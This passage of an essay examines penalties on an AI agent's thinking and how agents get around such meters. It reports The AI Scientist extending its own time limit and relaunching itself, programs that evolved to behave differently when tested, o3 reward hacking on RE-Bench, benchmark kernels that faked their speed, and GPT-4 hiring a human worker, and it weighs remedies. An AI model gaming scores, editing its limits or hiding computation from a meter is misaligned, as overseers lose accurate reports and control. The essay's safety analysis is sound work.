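They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation in total at run time. A charge on tokens or run-time computation would therefore favor the larger model, giving the designer about the same capability for a lower charge but less evidence of what the agent was doing.

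### Changing the limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which language models propose ideas for machine-learning research, run experiments and write papers. The developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it instead of making the code faster. Dharna and colleagues, who include some of the system's developers, report that it once changed a two-hour limit to four hours. In another run, it made an experiment script launch itself repeatedly until someone had to intervene. The developers found both changes in the edited code and described such attempts as easy to spot and fix.

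These incidents are weaker evidence of rule-breaking than they appear. According to the 2024 paper, the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", so little separated its code from the rest of the computer. The published instructions didn't forbid changing the time limit, and the limit the system changed seems to have been in the experiment file that the developers had asked it to edit. The system may have treated the timeout as another error to fix, but whatever the reason for the change, a limit that an agent can edit offers little protection.

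The system's incentives also differed from those of an agent under a cognition penalty. It lost an experiment's results if time ran out but was not penalized for the minutes it used before then, so it gained from a longer limit. An agent penalized for every minute would have more to gain from a clock that runs slow.

A much older experiment more closely resembles an attempt to keep a capability low. As Dharna and colleagues recount, Wilke and colleagues in 2001 studied computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. The researchers wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs eventually sped up anyway, because they had evolved to recognize the test and stop copying during it.

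This deception required no planning by the programs, because selection favored those that were slow in the test and fast elsewhere. Training under a length penalty could similarly favor a model that reasons briefly in training and at length in use, if it can tell the two situations apart.

### Fast times without fast programs

In 2025, METR reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often cheated on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* repeats the task on which METR had found cheating in almost every run. The agent has to speed up a script that trains a model but keep the trained model nearly identical to a reference version. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time. In all ten runs, o3 tried to get a good score without doing the training properly. A second language model detected the cheating by reading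 a record of each run.

Similar cases appeared when developers asked agents to speed up kernels, small programs that perform a calculation on a specialized chip. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early kernels seemed to run implausibly fast, at more than 1,000 times their previous speed. They had calculated an answer once and returned the stored copy whenever the timing test repeated the same problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that delayed the calculation until after the timed phase.

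Benchmark designers now look for other tricks. *CANN Bench* (2026) guards against kernels that pass the calculation to existing software, and *Omokage* (2026) has reviewers look for work moved into untimed setup and cleanup phases. An agent charged for thinking could similarly pass the work to other software or do it in phases that the meter doesn't cover.

But the agents in these cases weren't penalized for their own thinking. Their scores depended on the running time of the programs they wrote, so thinking about how to cheat didn't lower their scores. A cognition penalty would count that thinking against the agent, which is why Kinniment expects a mild agent to find fewer loopholes. This protection doesn't cover loopholes that a model discovers in training and later repeats out of habit.

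How much an agent can gain by cheating also depends on how the score varies with time. With a logarithmic score, making a program appear 1,000 times faster is worth about ten times as much as making it appear twice as fast. With a constant charge, the possible gain is smaller but grows with the charge. In Kinniment's model, where no plan is worth more than 1, an agent that disabled the meter could gain at most 0.2 per problem at a charge of 0.02, and at most 0.4 at a charge of 0.08.

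Even if a designer stopped every form of tampering, an agent could still lower the charge through legitimate improvements. *Omokage* allows agents to use a different algorithm if it solves the general problem the kernel is meant to solve. This rule suits a benchmark for finding faster programs, but not a designer who wants an agent to stay limited.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to cheat. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an instruction not to copy the reference model made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating from ten runs in ten to three in ten. With so few runs, the true rate under the warning could be from about 7% to 65%. When the experimenter presented the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* also relied on instructions,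 placing rules against cheating in every agent's first prompt, but such rules don't remove the advantage of cheating.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* discusses two earlier remedies for models that reason in no-thinking mode. One is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. This can give it the habit of using the modes properly, but answers that reason in no-thinking mode would still get a higher reward, so further training might weaken the habit.

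The other remedy is to cap the number of tokens in no-thinking mode. Suppose that, without reasoning, an easy question takes 100 tokens to answer and a hard one takes 800. A cap of 300 would catch a model that adds 400 tokens of hidden reasoning to the easy answer, but would also reject every proper answer to the hard question. A cap of 1,000 would allow the hard answer but leave room for 900 tokens of hidden reasoning in the easy one. To set the right cap for each question, the designers would need to know how long its answer should be without reasoning.

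*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the thinking and no-thinking modes within the network. On a broad test of knowledge, a 4-billion-parameter model with this separation gave no-thinking answers that were 38% shorter than those of a version fine-tuned without it. Words that signal reflection fell from 0.16 per answer to almost none. The separation therefore made the no-thinking label more trustworthy, while accuracy on this test stayed at 75.6%.

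Designers can also try to move thinking back into the text they count. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests four changes to training that make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. If the answer has to pass through that reasoning, a charge on tokens covers more of the thinking behind it, though it would still miss the computation inside each token.

The strongest defenses against false timings put the measurement beyond the agent's control. *SOL-ExecBench* runs its tests in an isolated environment and changes some conditions between repetitions to make it harder for programs to reuse old results. *CANN Bench* requires the submitted program to do the work itself and stay on the chosen chip, while the evaluator checks each case's output and controls the measurement.

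A kernel can meet these conditions because it does one calculation on one chip, but they are much harder to impose on an agent that can contact other computers or people. In a safety test that Dharna and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The testers had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, and they didn't charge GPT-4 for thinking. A charge on GPT-4's own tokens would not have counted the worker's effort.
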